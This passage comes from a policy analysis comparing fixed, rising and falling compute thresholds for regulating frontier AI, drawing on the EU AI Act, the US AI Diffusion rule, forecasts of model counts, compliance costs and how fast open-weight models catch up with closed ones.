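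A compute threshold tied to a fixed training cost of $100 million would rise much more slowly than the largest runs. At the 2024 estimate, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, the same money would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP five years later, a fivefold increase. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would be about a thousand times larger by then. Start-ups would remain exempt, but the law could come to cover many companies well behind the leaders as their budgets grew. A legislator who wants to cover only the leading laboratories therefore needs more than a cost test.

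### The European definition of high-impact capabilities

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest legal support for a rising threshold. It uses its compute threshold as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models, without mentioning any particular danger.

Heim and Koessler take this to mean a moving set of models, since the Act names no date for the comparison. On this reading, the Commission has to update the threshold as the frontier moves. The definition also implies a small k. Heim and Koessler put the frontier in mid-2024 at 10^25 to 10^26, and the EU threshold was at the bottom of that range, so k was at most about 1.

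The reading is persuasive, but it has the odd consequence that a model could lose its high-impact capabilities because a competitor released a better one, even though it could still do everything it did before. The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission also designate models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact ones. Heim and Koessler find this phrase somewhat unclear. If the standard for high-impact capabilities rises, the standard for equivalent capabilities presumably rises with it. The Commission could more easily keep an older model on the list for its wide use than for the great harm a few people could do with it.

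The Act's instructions for updating the threshold mention technological developments, but Heim and Koessler object that the instructions omit better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with the risks. The Act therefore fits the argument about new dangers much better than the argument for exempting harmless models.

### The American export rule of 2025

A US rule from January 2025 went further and made the increase automatic. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct, but it is still a useful example of how officials might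 write such a threshold.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. Officials would normally refuse the licence for most destinations. An exception allowed exports to companies based in the United States and 18 other places, mostly its allies, if the weights were stored securely.

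A further exemption made the threshold move. As the bureau explains in the preamble, a licence was unnecessary for any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks. In symbols:

T(t) = max(10^26, O(t))

O(t) is the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model at time t. In January 2025, the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold started at 10^26. It would have risen once O(t) passed that number. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know*, which describes a draft of the rule, calls this an automatic increase that keeps up with AI progress. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, similarly says that the scale could "float upwards".

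The official text supports both descriptions, but the export threshold follows the best open-weight model, not the largest training run. If the leaders reached 10^28 FLOP while the best open-weight model corresponded to 5 × 10^26, the export threshold would be 5 × 10^26, whereas the formula with k = 1 would give 10^27. The export threshold would rise only after a capability had spread, while the formula's threshold would rise as soon as the leader pulled ahead.

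The bureau's main reason for the exemption was that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model if a better one was free to download. It also expected foreign developers to keep offering powerful models, which would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective. Controlling frontier models would give the government time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide.

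This reasoning is convincing for export licences but less so for safety duties. A licence is meant to keep weights away from an adversary, so it achieves nothing once equivalent weights are public. A duty to test a model or report incidents can still be useful, because a company's model may harm people even if a similar one is public. The rule also let a developer raise the threshold for everyone by publishing a powerful model, and it did not restrict the publication itself.

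The wording was also inconsistent. One passage exempts closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, but the detailed note compares numbers of operations. The bureau believed that secret methods let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. A closed model could therefore have used fewer operations than the note allowed and still have been more powerful than any open-weight model. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the bureau to decide, so officials would have had to settle which comparison counted.

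Later American policy still focuses on closed frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for testing new models before release. Mitchell reports that the framework provides for voluntary government reviews of advanced frontier models and exempts open-weight ones, though officials were considering whether to include them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may simply want more American open-weight models. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot easily tell how it identifies a frontier model.

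### When a known capability drops below the threshold

Ball thinks raising the threshold to protect start-ups creates a new problem, because developers learn to fit the abilities of a large model into a small one. His example is GPT-4, which launched in March 2023 with, by his account, 1.8 trillion parameters (learned values). Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. This comparison somewhat overstates the fall in training compute, because developers can train a small model on far more data, and a model can match GPT-4 on benchmarks without matching all its capabilities. Still, it shows how quickly abilities once found only in models above a size-based threshold can appear in models below it.

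A rising threshold shortens the time before developers can build models with dangerous capabilities without coming under the law. Suppose such a capability first appears in the largest training run, and the threshold is kept at a tenth of the largest run. If efficiency triples each year while the largest runs grow fourfold, the gap between the compute needed for the capability and the threshold shrinks by a factor of twelve a year. After about 11 months, a developer could build a model with this capability without coming under the law. With a fixed threshold, this would take about 25 months.

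The result depends little on the disputed rate of efficiency gains. The capability falls below the threshold after about 13 months if efficiency doubles each year, and after about nine if it grows fivefold. Setting the threshold at a hundredth of the largest run would double these times. No fixed fraction of the largest run would keep the capability covered permanently unless progress stopped.

Supporters of a rising threshold can reply that it is only meant to give early warning, and that other laws should deal with known dangers. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all. Laws on the use of AI in hiring or education, basic duties for all general-purpose models, liability for damage and criminal law can apply to a model of any size. Transformer agrees that compute thresholds are a poor tool against problems such as sexual images made without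 consent or racial bias.

This is a good answer for harms that come from a particular use of AI and leave someone to sue or prosecute. It is weaker for the catastrophes that worry supporters of a falling threshold. A court can award damages only after the event, and a small company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Making biological weapons is already a crime, but these supporters fear that AI will make more people able to commit it. A law that addressed this without regulating small developers would have to regulate something else, such as the supply of dangerous biological materials.

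The reply also depends on legislators passing the other laws in time. With k = 1, they might have less than a year between when a capability first appears and when models below the threshold have it. California's Legislature has recognised that models behind the frontier may need further legislation, but has not set a date for it. Transformer says in a footnote that its case is about catching dangerous capabilities when they first emerge, and that whether thresholds should later rise or fall is "a tricky debate".

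## How many developers each rule would cover, and at what cost

Both sides rely on claims about how many developers a rule would cover. A falling threshold is hard to defend if it would soon cover thousands of small developers, and a rising one is hardly needed if a fixed threshold would cover only a handful of companies for years. Researchers have forecast how many models will cross a fixed threshold and how many will use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. They know much less about how many developers will build those models or what compliance will cost.

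### A forecast to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. The data come from a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. A model is notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train. About 450 entries include an estimate of training compute. Kumar and Manning fitted their trends to the 296 of these from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the database was probably still missing recent models.

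Kumar and Manning estimated how much computation the whole industry will use and then divided it among models of different sizes, rather than extrapolating the number of models directly. They assumed that computation for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3-fold from the database and 3.4-fold from a 2024 forecast of chip supply and spending. They gave the second estimate three times the weight of the first, a choice they call subjective.

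Kumar and Manning then assumed that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Companies use the rest mainly to run models for customers and do experiments. The largest model each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. In 2023, models within an order of magnitude of the largest one (Google's Gemini Ultra) took about 90% of all training compute, and models in the next order of magnitude down took about 9%. They assumed this pattern will continue. Their simulation draws models of each size until the compute for that size runs out. They ran it 1,000 times to get a median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

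| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | New models that year within an order of magnitude of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The total number of models covered by each fixed threshold grows by more each year, while the number of new models close to the largest one hardly changes. A stricter rising threshold, set at about a third of the compute of the largest training run, would cover a median of 6 to 8 new models a year.

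The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the columns for the fixed thresholds count every model released so far, while the last column counts only one year's releases. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives roughly 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, so the fixed threshold would cover a little over twice as many new models that year as the rising one, not five times as many. The yearly number matters more for duties a developer performs once per model, such as testing before release, while the total matters more for continuing duties, such as reporting incidents, at least while older models remain in use.

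### Why the number near the top stays steady

Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators may value a steady number of models, since they have to enforce the rules. However, the steadiness follows largely from the assumptions of the forecast. A simplified version of the method shows why:

N ≈ 0.9 / (s × a)

The number of new models a year within an order of magnitude of the largest is N = 0.9/(s × a), where 0.9 is the share of training compute that goes to this group, s is the largest model's own share, and a is the average size of a model in the group as a fraction of the largest. The industry's total compute does not appear in the formula, so its growth does not change N. In the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, s is about 0.16. If model sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a is about 0.39. This gives about 14 models a year, close to their median.

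The number of covered models, N, depends heavily on s, the largest model's share of all training compute. If one company is far ahead and s is 50%, N is about 5. If many companies train at a similar scale and s is only 5%, N is about 46. A rising threshold therefore keeps the number of covered models steady only if the market stays about as concentrated as it is now.

The database contains 7 models within an order of magnitude of the largest for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. For 2024, Kumar and Manning set the largest new model to the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was slightly smaller than Gemini Ultra, and their median rose to 31. When the largest runs stop growing, competitors can catch up, and a threshold that rises with the frontier covers more models.

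Kumar and Manning checked their method by running the simulation for 2020 to 2023, and every count in the database fell within the 90% range. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but the check is weaker than it sounds because they had fitted the trends to data that include those years, and some of the ranges are very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128.

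The forecast also isn't a direct count of the models a particular law would cover. It may be too high for the EU, because it includes models released only in China and image or video generators that may not count as general-purpose AI. It may be too low because it leaves out companies that modify another developer's model and could take on duties of their own. The database also misses many models well below the frontier, so the medians are closer to lower limits.

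### Epoch AI's projection and the count so far

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the same database but works in the opposite direction. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length. It then estimates how many models companies will release and how their sizes will compare with the largest. In the main scenario, about 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The figures for 2027 and 2030 match the projection that Crowell & Moring attributed to unnamed analysts. Kumar and Manning's median reaches about 80 at the end of 2028, roughly a year later than Epoch's projection.

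In Epoch AI's other scenarios, the number of models above the threshold varies widely with investment and competition. If investment levels off after the clusters already under construction, and only one or two companies keep up with the leader, about 60 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If investors come to expect widespread automation and the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, more than 500 do.

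In the same scenarios, the number of models a rising threshold would cover looks less predictable than Kumar and Manning's medians suggest. In 2030, 11 new models would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in the main scenario, 3 in the low one and 56 in the high one. Even 56 would be far below the total for a fixed threshold, but a regulator that hired staff for 11 models a year could not easily check that many.

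For 10^25 FLOP, the forecasts fit the available evidence fairly well. Epoch AI's list of models up to mid-2025 contains 33 that probably used at least that much compute, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning expected between 32 and 64 by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

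The number of models above 10^26 FLOP seems to be growing more slowly than forecast. Epoch AI's list has only two models with estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and the second estimate is speculative. The law firm Crowell & Moring put the number at "a handful" in July 2026, while Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of that year starts at 12. However, the law firm's figure is not a systematic count, and companies have published fewer training details in recent years. Epoch AI considers its most reliable compute estimates accurate only within a factor of three and its least reliable ones within a factor of thirty, so some models near a threshold may actually be on the other side of it.

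The size of the largest training run is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the largest run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3. Either growth has slowed or companies have not disclosed their larger runs. A threshold at a tenth of the largest known run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's fixed threshold. Adopting that rule to relieve smaller developers would at first increase the number of models covered.

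### Fewer developers than models

Most of the public forecasts count models, but the laws place many of their duties on developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models, and the other developers include Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. The two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from different companies.

A company can write one safety plan for all its models, so the cost of planning depends mainly on the number of developers. Developers have to repeat testing for each new model. If developers averaged the same number of models as on the list, the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2028 would come from about 30 developers. This is probably too high, because the leading companies will keep adding models. But a few dozen developers would still be far more than the small group California's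 legislators had in mind.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives a lower estimate of the burden. It argues for compute thresholds on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year. Five such companies would produce 5 to 10 runs a year, somewhat fewer than the 14 to 16 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. This argument works well for a threshold that stays near the frontier, but it is much less relevant to a fixed threshold in 2028, when most of the covered models would be well behind the leaders.

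The number of reports also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts training runs, and it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that required a separate report for every released version would receive many more reports from the same developers.

No comparable forecast exists for a falling threshold, and the data for one are poor. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Its projections could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more for models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the largest, a range that a falling threshold would soon reach.

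### What a given capability will cost

The number of developers a falling threshold would cover depends on how quickly the price of a given capability drops. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that this price falls about a thousandfold in five years. Most of the drop comes from better algorithms. The study assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which cuts the price by a factor of 100 to 180 over five years. If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, that cuts the price by another factor of about five, for a total between roughly 500 and 950.

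The projection also depends on new methods remaining widely available. CNAS notes that some leading laboratories have begun to withhold information about their most advanced models, which would slow the spread of capabilities if it continued. The cost of the largest training runs was also doubling about every ten months. CNAS therefore expects a few companies to dominate the frontier while many others reach capabilities that were once at the frontier.

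In *Certified Safe* (2024), Salvador applies these projections to a proposed American agency that would approve frontier models before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Salvador estimates that a model with the capabilities associated with 10^26 FLOP cost more than $150 million in 2024 and will cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Salvador sees reasons to move the agency's threshold in either direction, but thinks it would be unreasonable not to raise it, because the agency would otherwise regulate anyone with a few AI chips.

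This conclusion confuses the price of the capability with the price of 10^26 operations. The $1 million pays for the capability, which a developer could by then reach without crossing a fixed threshold of 10^26. The price of 10^26 operations falls much more slowly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, operations that cost $150 million in 2024 will cost about $39 million in 2028 and $20 million in 2030, still far more than a developer with a few chips could afford. The forecast is a strong objection to a falling threshold but gives little reason to raise a fixed one.

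The starting price is also uncertain. Heim and Koessler estimate it at about $70 million, less than half of Salvador's figure. A factor of two makes little difference to the forecast, because prices in it fall by more than that every year.

A steady decline from $150 million in mid-2024 to $1 million in mid-2028 would have brought the price to about $9 million by October 2026. At MIRI's rough price of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were close to the frontier in 2025, would each have cost about $4 million to $5 million. This suggests that prices may be falling faster than Salvador expected. The comparison is loose, because nobody had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP when Salvador wrote, so there was no actual set of capabilities for later models to match. The estimates for the two models also cover only the final training run, not failed attempts, staff or any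 larger models the developer may have copied from.

### An illustrative example

An invented case shows how far the rules could diverge in three years. In year 0, the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a run at the threshold costs $100 million. Each year, algorithmic efficiency triples, the largest run grows fivefold, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation. The tripling is only an assumption, since published estimates of efficiency gains vary widely.

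| Rule | Threshold in year 3 | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compute needed for the same capability in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.35 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| Fixed | 10^26 FLOP | $36 million | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Rising | 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP | $4.6 billion | 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP |

The falling threshold drops in proportion to the efficiency gain, and the rising one stays at a tenth of the largest run. Each cost is the $100 million scaled in proportion to the new threshold, then divided by 1.4 three times. The last column shows each threshold multiplied by 27, the total efficiency gain.

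The falling threshold still covers every model as capable as those it covered in year 0. But a run at the threshold now costs little more than $1 million, so the law would cover start-ups and well-funded university groups, including some whose models are harmless.

The fixed threshold spares most of these groups, but it also misses some capable models. By year 3, a developer could match the best model of year 0 with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $13.5 million, compared with about $1 billion for the original. If the best model of year 0 had been dangerous, the fixed threshold would miss models that match it and that a medium-sized company could afford.

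The rising threshold covers only developers who can spend billions of dollars on one run. It misses models that would have needed up to 340 times the compute of the largest run in year 0.

Kumar and Manning's assumptions also give a rough estimate of the number of models. In their data, each order of magnitude in model size accounts for about a tenth as much total compute as the one above it, so each contains about the same number of notable models. If that number is 15, the rising threshold in year 3 covers about 15 new models a year, the fixed one about 45 and the falling one about 70. The figure for the falling threshold is the least reliable because the database misses most small models, and the true number could easily be several hundred.

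The example probably overstates how high the rising threshold would go. By year 3 the largest run would cost about $46 billion, and few companies could keep increasing their spending at that rate. If the largest run only doubled each year, the rising threshold would reach 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and a run at that level would cost about $290 million. The falling threshold would not change, since it depends only on efficiency.

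### Cheap and expensive duties

The effect on a small developer depends at least as much on a rule's duties as on its threshold. The law firm Steptoe lists the additional duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of models with systemic risk: notifying the AI Office, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents. Notification takes little work because a developer normally knows how much compute it used. Incident reporting also takes little work until something goes wrong. Evaluation and risk reduction require skilled staff and computing time, and the developer has to repeat much of the work for each new model.

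Neither Kumar and Manning nor Epoch AI estimates the cost of compliance, and regulators do not seem to have published a figure per developer. To illustrate how the duties differ, suppose a notification costs $10,000 and a full evaluation by outside experts costs $1 million. Notification would add less than 1% to the training cost of the $1.35 million run in the example, while evaluation would add 74%. Evaluation would add about 3% to the cost of the $36 million run and about 0.02% to that of the $4.6 billion run.

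By the same figures, a legislator who wanted compliance to add no more than 5% to training costs could require outside evaluation only for runs that cost at least $20 million, or about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP in year 3. The legislator could require notification for runs that cost as little as $200,000, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On these assumptions, a falling threshold is affordable for notification but not for outside evaluation.

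*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that policymakers worried about barriers to competition could use the cost of compute as the threshold. They could also exempt small businesses to encourage start-ups.

Delay can burden developers more than paperwork does. *Certified Safe* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 32.5 months to review a new drug in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be very long in an industry where, according to Salvador, no company's lead lasts more than a year. Developers face this kind of delay mainly when they need approval before training or release. A law that only requires a notice or a published safety plan avoids most of it.

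### Staff and budgets for regulators

Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain governments' ability to enforce the rules. They say a government could respond by hiring more staff and reducing the duties on less risky models, or by excluding some models from the law. Judging which is realistic would require knowing how many people at the EU's AI Office and the Californian and New York agencies will work on these laws, and how long each case takes. Public figures on both appear to be lacking.

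Older regulators offer a rough comparison. According to *Certified Safe*, the part of the FAA that certifies aircraft employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, or about $150,000 for each of the roughly 30,000 products the agency supervises. At that rate, supervising the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^26 FLOP would cost about $12 million a year, and supervising the 165 above 10^25 would cost about $25 million.

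These sums are small for a national government, but they are probably too low. Most of the products the FDA regulates are familiar and have been on the market for years, while every new frontier model may do something no earlier model could. Regulators also have trouble hiring qualified staff. Salvador cites research showing that about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates. Fees from developers could help pay for staff, and industry fees already cover slightly more than half of the FDA's medical safety budget. But a fee large enough to matter would further burden small firms.

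Salvador considers the number of firms a minor problem because so few can afford to train a frontier model. This is reasonable for a threshold near the frontier. But the falling threshold in the example might cover several hundred models a year, and an agency could not examine each one as closely as the FAA examines a new aircraft. It could still keep a register of notifications and choose a few models to examine.

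According to the European Commission, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models and of AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. Raising the compute threshold would free some of the office's staff for this work, though possibly not many. An official said in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information. If that pattern continues, the few companies that a rising threshold still covers may take up much of the office's time.

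## Whether a known capability stays dangerous once many can build it

A falling threshold justifies the burden it puts on developers only if a capability is still dangerous once many of them can reproduce it. If society learns to cope with each new capability before it spreads, duties on small and late developers protect few people, so a rising threshold can exempt them with little harm. But if some capabilities stay dangerous indefinitely, each developer it exempts may add to the risk.

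### Why large developers usually meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how spending on training turns into performance in two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Price-performance determines how many operations a developer's training budget buys. Algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model trained with those operations performs, such as how accurately it predicts text. Both improve over time. As a result, developers need less money to reach a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same spending achieves a higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

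The access effect can be very large. In 2017, training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, cost over $1,000. By 2021, it cost $5.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can afford to train a model with some dangerous capability. As methods and chips improve, the large company can afford it first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. The large company also keeps improving. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, gives a version of this example in which the large company has already reached a second, more dangerous capability by the time the smaller company reaches the first.

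Real developers differ from the ones in this example. The leaders' budgets have grown much faster than other developers', and the leaders increasingly keep their best methods secret, both of which increase their lead. A performance ceiling reduces that lead, because a leader that has almost solved a problem has little left to gain while others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

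The example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware can use it immediately, and nobody can withdraw it. Theft can have a similar effect, though at first only the thief gains access.

Both sides of the threshold dispute can use this analysis. Supporters of a rising threshold can point out that regulators will usually find new dangers by watching the largest developers. Heim and Pilz agree that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Supporters of a falling threshold can ask what happens after that. Pilz and colleagues want strict oversight of the largest developers, preparation for the spread of what these developers discover, and limits on the spread of any capability that society cannot defend against. Their model explains who reaches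 a capability and in what order, but not how much harm follows.

### What raises and lowers the risk after a capability spreads

The expected yearly harm from a capability can be written as a product of four quantities:

H = M × u × h × d

M is the number of people or groups with the capability, u is the average number of harmful uses each attempts per year, h is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage when one does. The formula is a simplification, since a few skilled attackers may matter more than thousands of incompetent ones, but it separates factors that people often discuss together.

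Diffusion raises M. It may also raise u, because a company can ban a suspicious customer from a model it runs, but nobody can ban a person who has downloaded the weights. The other forces mostly work in the opposite direction. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. Its three kinds of adaptation correspond to the last three quantities in the formula.

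Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer criminals try (avoidance, which lowers u). It can train staff to recognise the emails and let very few people open the sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed (defence, which lowers h). It can also keep false documents among the real ones, which makes a successful theft less useful to the thief (remedy, which lowers d).

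Defences have to improve a great deal to offset wide diffusion. If a hundred times as many people have a capability and new defences stop 90% of the attempts that used to succeed, expected harm still rises tenfold. The defences would have to stop 99% to keep expected harm level. This calculation assumes that the new users are as malicious as the earlier ones, which is probably too pessimistic for a capability that spreads mainly to ordinary businesses.

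Newer AI models can help defenders. Because of the performance effect, leading developers generally have better models than attackers, and can use them to find software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Even when their models are near a performance ceiling, leading developers can run more copies. But Pilz and colleagues point out that better models help more against some threats than others. A very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat worse one. Some defences also have drawbacks. For example, software that protects people from AI-written manipulation may have to read their private messages.

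These forces are why Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. To allow for society's adaptation, the earlier formula for a falling threshold needs one more term:

T(t) = T0 × (c / g)^t

Here g is again the yearly efficiency factor, and c is the factor by which a year of adaptation raises the training compute a model would need, with unchanged methods, to be as risky as before. With g at 3 and c at 2, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to about 3 × 10^25 after three years, compared with 3.7 × 10^24 without adaptation. If c equals g, the threshold stays the same, and if c is larger, it rises.

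Nobody has measured c, and it could be less than 1. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that malicious actors may become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and that AI may help attackers more than defenders. The threshold would then have to fall faster than efficiency improves, so their upper limit holds only if these conditions do not get worse. They also say a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society adapts too slowly.

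### Adaptation buffers

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that governments can rely on controlling capabilities for long. They report that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Rules aimed at a fixed level of capability might one day apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules aimed at relative performance may remain feasible for longer, but society would also need to adapt.

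Helen Toner's post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* makes a similar distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has a frontier target and can watch the few largest computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from using AI to attack a power grid has a fixed-capability target, and AI with that capability gets cheaper to build every year. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

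She proposes that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During this time they know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, using the best models for cyber defence, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

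A falling threshold keeps targeting the same capability, so Toner's argument counts against it. She objects to the idea that governments could keep dangerous models from malicious people indefinitely. A ban or a licence would have to do that, so her argument counts more against those than against a law that only requires small developers to give notice. Toner also supports modest delays, such as the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while equivalent open-weight models follow months or years later.

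A buffer can also start earlier, if testers recognise a capability before or soon after it appears. Duties on the largest developers can serve this early recognition, a purpose that fits a rising threshold well. But the buffer protects people only if someone uses it to build defences, and Toner doesn't claim that this effort will succeed. She is not optimistic if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

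### How soon others catch up

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) confirms that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the lag is about seven months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the general gap at four to eight months. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If this applies to Epoch AI's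 estimate, the true lag could be closer to eight months. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

Open-weight models have used far less training compute to catch up with closed models. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, scores 147.4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in December 2025, scores 146.5 and used about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate speculative. The compute gap is smaller for GPT-5, whose estimate is also speculative. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it about six months later with an eleventh of the compute.

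Both open-weight models are below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Open weights can therefore spread a capability well before the times calculated earlier for a rising threshold, because that calculation covered only developers who train their own models. They also limit how much a falling threshold can reduce misuse. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, testing the next small developer's equivalent model cannot keep the capability from criminals. Duties on a developer behind the frontier are most useful before the first open-weight release with that capability.

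A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a high-end gaming card with 32 gigabytes. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent the necessary hardware, but a hobbyist would struggle to run the model.

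Home users have to wait for smaller models. Toner writes that a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. The wait may now be shorter, judging by Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 in February 2026, slightly below the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 had scored ten months earlier. Epoch lists Flash as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. A model of that size needs about 18 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming card. This is a single comparison with overlapping margins of error, and compressing a model can make it somewhat worse, but a lag of about a year for consumer hardware seems plausible.

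### Cyberattacks

General benchmarks are poor measures of particular dangers, so tests for specific hazards are more useful. The best evidence on how capabilities spread concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

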